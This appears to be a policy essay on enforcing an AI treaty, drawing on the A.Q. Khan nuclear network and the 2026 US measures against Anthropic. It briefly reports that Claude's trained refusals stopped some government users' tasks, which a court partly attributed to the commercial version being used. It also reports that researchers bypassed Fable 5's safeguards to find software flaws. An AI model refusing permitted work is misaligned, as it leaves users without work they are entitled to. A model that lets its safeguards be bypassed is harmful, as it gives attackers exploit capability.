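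Nobody has published a document that confirms these requests. Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* records that the State Department declined to comment because the events were "long in the past". Richard Barlow, who analyzed Pakistan's nuclear program for the CIA from the mid-1980s, told Slijper that American officials constantly complained to the Dutch about Slebos and Khan, and that the Dutch did nothing. His recollection doesn't contradict the 1975 request, which came before his time, but it is hard to reconcile with the one in 1986. They could both be true, because a spy agency can ask an ally to leave a suspect alone while diplomats from the same country demand action.

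Lubbers also had a reason to blame Washington, since he ran the Ministry of Economic Affairs when it learned about the steel tubes. When a security officer at Urenco's Dutch plant reported Khan's odd questions, his superiors in The Hague told him to leave the matter alone. That supports the claim that somebody in government protected Khan, but not that the CIA had asked for it. An American request in 1975 seems plausible but is unproven. The evidence that Dutch officials knew a good deal and rarely acted is much stronger.

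In 1980 the Dutch government also gave parliament a censored, public version of a secret report on Khan, leaving out the report's statement that he had obtained parts of the 4-M technology. *Argos* disclosed the omission 25 years later. VPRO's announcement of the program, *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), adds that centrifuges found in Iran and Libya were based on this technology.

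Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 1981 but did not seek Khan's arrest, because they had no prospect of extraditing him. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. The case relied on letters he had written to former colleagues after returning to Pakistan, asking for secret information. He appealed, arguing that he had never properly received the summons. On 28 March 1985 the appeals court annulled the conviction and the summons, according to *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan* (2005), a report by the Dutch archives inspectorate.

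The court had not found Khan innocent, so prosecutors could have summoned him again, but they chose not to. The chronology in Carnegie Endowment (2005) says that nobody could serve papers on him because Pakistani security guarded him. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch chronicle of the nuclear industry, Lubbers said that the CIA had also pressed the Dutch not to issue a new summons, and that Washington always had the last word in such cases. Both reasons could be true, but a new conviction would still have made it harder for Khan to travel and do business in Europe, even if he never went to prison. Instead, he entered the Netherlands in 1992 with the help of the head of the security service, against the government's wishes, as *Argos* reported in VPRO's *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten*.

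In January 2004 two of the judges who had convicted Khan asked to see the court file, and the archivist found it missing. One of them, Anita Leeser, suspected the CIA. "We just don't lose things like that," she said, according to Dawn's *Dutch court loses Dr Qadeer*. The justice minister concluded that the CIA was not involved in the disappearance, but a speaker in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained that the minister could not say for certain what had happened to the file. Courts do lose files, and there is no direct evidence of theft.

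Dutch officials detected Khan early, and Pakistan's program was only beginning in 1975. Letting him go may have produced useful intelligence about his suppliers, but it also gave him almost three more decades to operate. Parties to an AI treaty could face the same temptation if one of their intelligence services discovered someone smuggling restricted chips. An arrest would stop one shipment, while surveillance might reveal the data center receiving the chips. The agency making this choice has an interest in continuing to watch, and other parties may never learn that it could have stopped the smuggler.

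### The confession and the pardon

Pakistan's government was protecting one of its own senior officials. Khan had headed a state laboratory until 2001, when President Pervez Musharraf, a general who had taken power in a coup, removed him and made him an adviser. After Libya and Iran gave inspectors information about their suppliers, Pakistani investigators questioned Khan and several colleagues. On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed on television, in English, taking full responsibility and saying the government had never authorized his activities. Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

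Officials said that a trial of the "father of the Pakistani bomb" could have caused an uprising. Slijper doubts that this was the only reason for not trying him, because Khan could have used a trial to discredit Pakistani generals and politicians, as well as people abroad. Junkers would have had much the same defense if Weimar prosecutors had charged him. The pardon helped the government more than simply not prosecuting Khan would have, because it came with a confession that cleared everyone else.

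Pakistan did not let the United States or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, question Khan directly. It offered to relay their written questions and his answers. In 2005 it also sent old centrifuge parts to the agency, which compared them with equipment found in Iran. This helped establish the source of enriched uranium traces on the Iranian machines. But foreign investigators could not follow up an evasive answer or ask Khan, out of his guards' hearing, which officers had known.

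The restrictions on Khan both punished him and kept him quiet. In July 2007 the government let him receive friends and visit relatives. On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a free man, under an arrangement with the government whose security terms remained confidential. The United States said he was still a proliferation risk. The security services continued to control his movements, and foreign investigators still could not question him. He died in 2021 and received a state funeral.

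### The Swiss cabinet destroys the evidence

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialized in vacuum valves, had worked with Khan since the 1970s. He and his sons, Marco and Urs, helped with the Libyan order from the late 1990s, and the family's accounts received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir's orders. They also worked for the CIA. A contract dated 18 June 2003 promised them $1 million through a front company. According to earlier press reports, Urs had worked for the agency from about 2000, but Friedrich testified that he made the first contact himself, and Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, thought his answers pointed to 2003.

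Swiss prosecutors opened a case in October 2004. They wanted to charge the Tinners with trafficking and also to investigate the spying, since spying for a foreign state is a crime in Switzerland. Prosecuting such political offenses requires the cabinet's permission, which it refused in August 2007. On 14 November the cabinet ordered the police to destroy the seized files, including plans for nuclear weapons, under IAEA supervision. The justice ministry had warned that the files created a proliferation risk and that the United States was pressing Switzerland to hand them over or destroy them. It also recognized that the criminal case would probably collapse. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 computer files.

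The cabinet argued that the treaty on nuclear non-proliferation did not allow Switzerland to keep bomb plans. This was a serious concern because a leak could have helped another country build a weapon. But Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case* reports that the parliamentary committee overseeing Swiss intelligence found the order to destroy the plans disproportionate, and that its chairman said the government had acted under pressure. The committee later opposed a plan to shred about 100 more pages. According to Swissinfo's *Planned shredding of nuclear papers “illegal”*, one member said that no international obligation required the shredding, and the committee noted that the IAEA considered Switzerland able to store the papers safely.

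This legal shield partly failed. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a copy of the police report, with 39 binders of attachments, in an archive. Other governments and the IAEA also had copies of some of the evidence. *Prozess Causa Tinner* (Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter, 2025) recounts that an investigating judge recommended charges in 2010 and criticized the cabinet for obstructing the courts. In 2011 the Tinners agreed to plead guilty to promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons.

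The Swiss Federal Criminal Court accepted the agreement in September 2012. Friedrich received a suspended sentence of 24 months, Marco 41 months and Urs 50 months. The sons had already spent about that long in custody, so nobody went back to prison. The judges wrote that five years would have been right for the sons and considerably more for the father, but they approved the lighter sentences because, with so much evidence gone, an ordinary trial might have ended in an acquittal or run out of time.

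Destroying the files also hurt the Tinners' defense. They wanted credit for helping the CIA, but the records of that work were gone, and the United States had not provided legal assistance. The court found no proof that they had acted mainly from good motives, and pointed out that the secret work was itself an offense under Swiss law. If the CIA had told Swiss prosecutors what the family had contributed, the Tinners might have received a lighter sentence openly, without the cabinet having to interfere.

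Switzerland came closer to a normal trial than Pakistan did because the people investigating the Tinners did not all answer to the cabinet. Parliament could criticize the order, prosecutors could keep looking for copies, and judges could explain in public what had gone missing. In the earlier formula, the cabinet reduced q, the chance that a detected violation is punished, but lacked the control to reduce it to zero.

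### Alone, tolerated or under orders

Pakistan's official position is that Khan acted without permission, for money, and exploited the independence that a secret laboratory needed. His dealings with Libya fit this explanation best. Private companies received large payments, and Khan and Tahir had parts made in Malaysia, South Africa, Turkey and Switzerland, which they would have had little reason to do if they could have openly used the workshops at Kahuta. But Tahir said that Khan had first arranged for centrifuges to go to Libya from Pakistan itself. The army guarded the laboratory, so either someone in authority noticed complete centrifuges leaving the country or the laboratory's security was very poor.

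Khan withdrew his confession in 2008, saying he had not made it of his own free will. He told journalists that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, when Musharraf was in power. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter, supplied by Khan and apparently written by a North Korean official, that described payments to Pakistani officers. The officers denied receiving them and called the letter a forgery. Albright and Rietz think Khan's claim that he only followed orders has little credibility and was an attempt to restore his reputation. But he had an equally strong motive to confess, since he was pardoned in return, so neither statement is much use without other evidence.

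Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan acted outside government authority in Iran and Libya, and went beyond what the government had approved in North Korea. Slijper thinks a mixture of poor control and "possibly silent consent" by successive governments is a better explanation. The evidence of some official involvement is strongest for North Korea, because Pakistan was buying missiles from it at the time and Khan's laboratory handled the missile program. American officials recalled that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, had warned them in 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off aid. Beg denied it. Official support probably varied by customer, with the most for the North Korean deals and the least for the Libyan ones.

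### How the answer decided the penalties

If Khan's sales were acts of the Pakistani state, other governments could use penalties meant for states, such as suspending aid or trade. American law, for example, generally requires the President to cut off military and most economic aid to a country that delivers enrichment equipment abroad without international safeguards, though the President can waive this. If Khan acted privately, the available penalties were criminal trials, frozen assets and sanctions against named people. By blaming Khan alone, Pakistan protected itself from the penalties meant for states. It then pardoned him, which protected him from prosecution at home.

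Pakistan's claim that Khan acted without authorization did not settle whether the state was legally responsible, because a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they disobey orders. Khan was arguably acting in that capacity when he shipped his laboratory's own centrifuges as its director, but probably not when he helped organize a factory in Malaysia as an adviser. No international court examined either argument.

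Even if Khan's sales had been attributed to Pakistan, they would not have violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping other countries get the bomb, because Pakistan has never joined the treaty. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state that helps another break a treaty is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. Pakistan therefore would not have been responsible for helping Iran and Libya break the treaty, although both were parties and had broken their own commitments. A country outside an AI treaty could likewise sell chips or training methods to a cheating party without breaking the treaty itself.

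After the confession, the United States gave little weight to the doubts. It needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan, publicly accepted that Pakistan's leadership had not been involved, and in June 2004 named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons. In January 2009 it imposed sanctions on Khan, Tahir and others. The sanctions could hurt a businessman who needed American banks, but they could not hurt Khan, a retired official living in Islamabad.

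### What Resolution 1540 changed

On 28 April 2004, less than three months after the pardon, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. President George W. Bush had called for such a measure at the United Nations in September 2003, before the seizure of the *BBC China*. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favor.

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding duties on every member state, so the resolution also bound countries that had not joined the weapons treaties. It forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such activities, protect sensitive materials, and control exports, with penalties for violations. These requirements addressed a weakness in the Khan case, where some of the network's suppliers worked in countries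 with few relevant export laws. Pakistan passed a new law in September 2004 that allows up to 14 years in prison for illegal nuclear exports, and Malaysia adopted a general law on strategic trade in 2010.

The main ban, however, applies only to non-state actors, which a footnote defines as people or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces how a broader initiative was narrowed to a code that the Council's five permanent members could accept. All five have nuclear weapons, and none wanted a resolution that would criminalize its own weapons scientists.

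This definition gives a government that shelters a trafficker two ways to avoid prosecuting him. It can say that he had lawful authority, in which case the duty to outlaw non-state trafficking does not cover him. The footnote leaves unclear whether authority is still "lawful" when the state gives it in breach of a treaty. Or the government can say that he acted privately, pass a suitable law, and then fail to enforce it. That would break the resolution, which requires enforcement as well as legislation, and active protection might also count as forbidden support. But the committee that the Council created receives reports on implementation and cannot order a prosecution, cancel a pardon or question a suspect. The Council itself could impose sanctions, but only if no permanent member vetoed them.

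The duty to control exports is wider, because it covers nuclear goods regardless of who sends them. But the exporting government's own customs officers and prosecutors must enforce it, and they would have to act against an official their superiors wanted to protect.

An AI treaty that copied the resolution's definition would cover private labs and chip smugglers but leave out anyone acting on official orders. Its drafters could instead require a government to respond when another party presents good evidence of a prohibited project on its territory. The government would have to either accept state responsibility for the project or prosecute the people who ran it, with no pardon until foreign investigators had questioned them. Pakistan could not have met that requirement in 2004 by blaming Khan and then pardoning him, but the United States would still have had to be willing to insist on it.

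## The powers the United States used and threatened against Anthropic in 2026

A.Q. Khan's suppliers wanted to sell, and governments shielded them from prosecution. In 2026, by contrast, the United States put pressure on Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government threatened to compel the company, then barred it from defense contracts. In June, in a separate dispute about cybersecurity, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market for more than two weeks.

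A government that wanted a private lab to continue work prohibited by a treaty would probably use the same statutes that the United States used or threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, though no order that year told a company to break a treaty or told Anthropic to build a more dangerous system. Two courts have examined some of the statutes, with different results.

### From the ultimatum to the appeals court

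American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited two other uses. That fall the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

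On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

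Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, but the negotiations continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" to a contract.

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her. One of the two laws requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there. On 8 April, three judges of that court declined to pause the designation while they considered the challenge, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

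| Government action | Legal basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel supply, 24 February | Defense Production Act | Hegseth did not carry it out |
| Ban on use by federal agencies, 27 February | None cited | Lin ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out, 27 August |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | None cited | Lin struck it down, 27 August |
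| Supply-chain designation, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Lin struck it down, 27 August |
| Supply-chain exclusion, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1, 25 September |
| Restriction on two models, 12 June | Export control law | Commerce Department withdrew it, 30 June |

The two rulings do not formally contradict each other, because each court reviewed a different designation. Neither court reviewed the export restriction or decided whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed Hegseth to carry out his threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. On 20 November, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

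### Two laws against sabotaged equipment

Congress wrote both supply-chain laws to keep hostile suppliers out of government computer systems. Section 3252, from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

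Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Military regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, did it instead. He warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

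Section 4713, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the government doesn't have to call the supplier an adversary. It also requires a written finding that less intrusive measures wouldn't be enough. The agency normally has to give notice first, but can delay it in an urgent case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude. They reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. They also accepted that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. In their view, the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US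 appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges disagreed partly because they used different definitions and partly because they read the same incidents differently. Lin found that Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control had occurred because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority in Washington treated such refusals as evidence of a security risk. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That reasoning could apply to almost any large AI model, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

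Both laws let the government refuse to buy from a company but not force it to build anything. In the San Francisco case, the Justice Department conceded that the section 3252 designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's announcement had gone much further, and customers who believed it had good reason to leave before a court corrected it.

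### Three powers in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Title I contains its powers of compulsion, and Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains general provisions, including the authority the Biden administration used to make AI companies report on their training. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but his analysis of the Act gives considerable weight to the government's arguments.

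Title I allows three kinds of order:

- A priority order moves the government to the front of the line. The company sells what it already sells, and other customers wait. The Pentagon uses these orders routinely, including for software, and their legality is well established.
- A compelled contract requires a company to accept work that it would rather refuse. Federal agencies have read this power to include products the company does not normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly.
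- An allocation order controls where materials, services and facilities go, and on what conditions. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has otherwise hardly used the power.

A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a maximum of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Under the regulations, a company may normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. The order must be for national defense. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, considers this limit weak because administrations of both parties have kept expanding their definition of national defense.

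Most of the Act, including Titles I and III, was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but it probably did not lapse. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that Trump invoked it on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, and EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) describes a memorandum authorizing purchases and financial aid. Those are Title III powers, which he could not lawfully have used if the Act had expired. This evidence of a renewal is indirect, and it does not show which law extended the Act or for how long. It may have been a stopgap funding law. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports that the law signed on 2 September extended some other authorities, on technology funding and cybersecurity, until 11 December.

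A longer renewal was also before Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved it in April by 41 votes to 0, but by mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. It would extend the Act to 2031 and allow the President to use Title I's priority powers only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A President can act alone in declaring a national emergency, so this limit would do little to stop one who wanted to run a secret AI project.

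### Changed terms and forced retraining

Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that Hegseth could have made of Anthropic. One was to provide Claude as it was, without the contractual limits, and the other was to retrain Claude to remove the model's own restrictions. He thinks the government has an arguable, perhaps slightly better, case for changing the terms, because the allocation power lets the President set conditions. Retraining looks more like an order for a new product. It also raises a free-speech question, since a court might treat decisions about how a model behaves as editorial choices.

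The facts that came out later partly support the distinction. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the military were purely contractual. The company could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Deleting them would have changed the contract without changing the model. On these facts, Hegseth was demanding different terms, which is the interpretation that favors the government.

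But Anthropic also trains some restrictions into Claude. If the Pentagon had won the legal right to use Claude for an autonomous attack and the model had declined the task, the Pentagon would next have demanded retraining. Anthropic already made special versions of Claude for national security customers, so the government could have argued that another version was something the company ordinarily supplied. The distinction between what a company ordinarily supplies and what it doesn't is clear for a contract change or a completely new model, but less clear for the customized models a government is most likely to want.

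A treaty violation would usually involve a new model. Suppose a treaty capped the size of training runs and a President ordered a lab to exceed the cap. The lab could argue that it had no such product to sell, that Congress had not clearly authorized the order, and that Congress had made the work illegal. The government's one textual argument in reply would be that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would stretch this definition to cover forced retraining, and a prohibited training run should be even harder to defend.

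A government could avoid that argument by leaving the lab alone and taking the computing power. A priority order would require a cloud company to provide its ordinary service, renting out chips, to the government ahead of other customers. An allocation order could assign whole data centers to a government project. The cloud company might never learn what the chips were being used to train. The Act does not conscript researchers, so this approach would be most useful to a government that already had a capable team.

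The government may not need a formal order. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. The threat did not work on Anthropic, but by then other leading companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well.

### The export letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models with the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter suspended access to both models for every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality,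 so it switched off both models for everybody.

The government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports a different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass was serious and that officials restricted the models only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

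The government never published the letter. It was probably an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

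The legal basis is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers that allow somebody to run a copy. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so Commerce could plausibly restrict which of Anthropic's employees handled the weights. Ordinary users never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and export rules have traditionally not covered such remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to it, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it adequately. Commerce could argue that some dangerous answers were themselves controlled technology, but then it would have to explain why it had also blocked harmless ones.

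The government lifted the export controls before any court ruled on them. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important models, a share of its computing power for testing and research, and dedicated staff for joint projects.

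This power would help Commerce enforce an AI treaty, since it led a company to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people within hours. But the officials who decide whether to send a letter serve the President, and they could withhold one from a favored lab just as quietly. In a covert project, the ban on foreign staff could also give the government a lawful reason to remove the employees with the closest ties to other parties to the treaty, some of whom might otherwise have become whistleblowers.

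### Shares in place of orders

A government can also gain influence over a company by buying part of it. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, a chipmaker, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel described the stake as passive. The government got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. The pending renewal of the Defense Production Act would also put conditions on share purchases made under that law.

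A 10 percent stake in a frontier lab would give the government less power over a particular training run than a written order would. As with a state-owned enterprise, the government would have a financial reason to be lenient with the lab. That reason would be small at 10 percent and much larger under the proposals for full nationalization. A visible state shareholder might also drive away foreign customers, so one corporate deterrent could strengthen as another weakened.

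### Immunity for companies that obey

The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability when they obey orders issued under it. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4557, no one can be held liable for "damages or penalties" for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This section has been in the Act since 1950 and is exempt from the expiry date that applies to most of the Act, so the protection remains even if the powers lapse.

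"Damages" clearly covers lawsuits by customers and other private plaintiffs. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied the section to an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late because the military wanted its production first, and the court accepted informal government pressure as well as formal orders as grounds for protection. However, in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, holding that the section gives companies a defense in court but does not require the government to reimburse their settlements.

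It is less clear whether "penalties" in section 4557 includes criminal punishment. The word normally does, and the Act's own section on prison terms is headed "Penalties". Section 4558 also supports a defendant's case. It states that, with one exception, nothing in the Act gives immunity from "civil or criminal liability" under antitrust law, and Congress would have had little need to rule out criminal immunity for one kind of offense if the Act never granted any. A prosecutor could answer that Congress mentioned criminal liability in section 4558 because it did so when it meant it, and that courts do not lightly infer permission to commit crimes. The reading that includes criminal penalties seems somewhat better, but the wording is not conclusive. A defendant could also argue, independently of section 4557, that it is unfair to convict somebody for doing what the government said was lawful.

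Whether the shield would protect a company that broke a law implementing an AI treaty depends mostly on what Congress wrote in that law. Congress could state that section 4557 is no defense to prohibited training, and this later, specific statute would prevail over the general one of 1950. If the law didn't mention section 4557, courts would try to give effect to both. The company would argue that section 4557 exists for orders that turn out to be illegal. The prosecutor would argue that an order to commit a crime was never issued "pursuant to" the Act. The prosecutor's argument would be strongest if the order was obviously unlawful and the company knew it. A company with a signed order from the President and a legal opinion from the Justice Department would have a good chance of winning.

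The immunity would probably also block state penalties, such as California's fines for frontier developers, because federal law overrides state law. But it protects only those who comply with orders under this Act, so it would not cover compliance with the export letter of June 2026, which relied on a different law. If Anthropic had given in to Hegseth's ultimatum and signed a new contract, it would have had to rely on the 1976 decision to argue that a threat was enough for immunity. A company that wants immunity therefore has a reason to insist on a formal written order.

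That order would also settle whether the conduct is attributable to the state, since it would be a written instruction from the state. If another party to the treaty obtained the order, that party could use it to prove that the government had breached the treaty.

Section 4557 cannot bind foreign courts, which apply their own countries' laws. If France made it a crime to take part in prohibited AI training anywhere in the world, a French court might consider American compulsion when deciding guilt or punishment, but French law would determine how much it mattered. The company could not count on sharing the American government's immunity, as NSO Group's failed claim showed, so its assets in France would be at risk. An engineer who never left the United States again would be fairly safe, but staying would be a real restriction for someone with family or a career abroad.

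### The telephone companies and Qwest

Congress can also grant immunity afterward, as it did for the telephone companies in 2008. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the court orders that federal law required, and large American carriers helped. After newspapers revealed the program in December 2005, customers filed some forty lawsuits. One law they relied on allowed at least $1,000 in damages for each person affected, so a carrier with tens of millions of customers could in theory have owed tens of billions of dollars.

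The administration told Congress that companies would stop cooperating if these suits went ahead. Opponents replied that the suits were the best chance of getting a court to rule on the program. Congress sided with the administration in July 2008 and passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had been assured in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorized by the President. The Attorney General could submit that evidence in secret. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

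The 2008 law gave immunity from civil suits and blocked state regulators' investigations. It did not formally grant immunity from federal prosecution, though prosecution was never likely. Customers could still sue the government, and they tried for more than a decade, until courts dismissed the main case because it would have exposed state secrets.

This episode should reduce the penalty an AI company expects for helping with a covert project. Its lawyers could tell the directors that Congress had rescued companies in a similar position, although that rescue took two and a half years and was uncertain until shortly before the vote. An AI treaty could make such a rescue less likely by declaring that retroactive immunity for prohibited work is itself a breach. Congress could still pass an immunity law, but the other parties could then object to a public act without having to find a hidden data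 center.

Qwest, a Denver telephone company, refused to take part. USA Today reported in 2006 that the agency had asked the large carriers for customers' call records and that Qwest had wanted a court order first. Agency officials reportedly appealed to patriotism and suggested that refusing might affect Qwest's chances of winning classified contracts. The company kept refusing under two chief executives.

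The first of them, Joseph Nacchio, went to prison for insider trading. He claimed that the agency had withdrawn lucrative contracts because he refused, and that he still expected that income when he sold his shares. The jury never heard this defense in full, partly because it involved classified information. Nacchio also had a motive to make the claim, since he faced prison, so it is weak evidence of retaliation. There is better evidence that a company could refuse, because Qwest stayed in business for years afterward and avoided much of the litigation its competitors faced. But the agency had several other carriers, so the program continued without Qwest.

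### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic's experience in 2026 offers some encouragement to a company that wants to refuse the government. Lin suspended the February measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government did not use the Defense Production Act, and in April it was discussing how to use the first version of Mythos while still defending the claim that Anthropic was a security threat. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Government lawyers argued in San Francisco that Anthropic had suffered little, because its valuation had risen and its federal contracts were still in place. Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the damage.

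Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, including between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. Anthropic made these estimates while asking courts for help, but the government did not rebut the ones in San Francisco. Few smaller developers could risk such losses or pay for two lawsuits at once.

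The Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 survived the September ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that this leaves American firms open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. The court's majority would say that the Pentagon merely declined to depend on a supplier it did not trust, but the practical effect on a company deciding whether to resist is much the same.

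The case is a poor guide to a treaty violation. In February Anthropic refused to sign a contract that no law required it to sign. When it received a legal order in June, it complied the same day, although it considered the order mistaken. Willful violations of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would disobey a formal order under that law or the Defense Production Act while waiting for a judge to rule.

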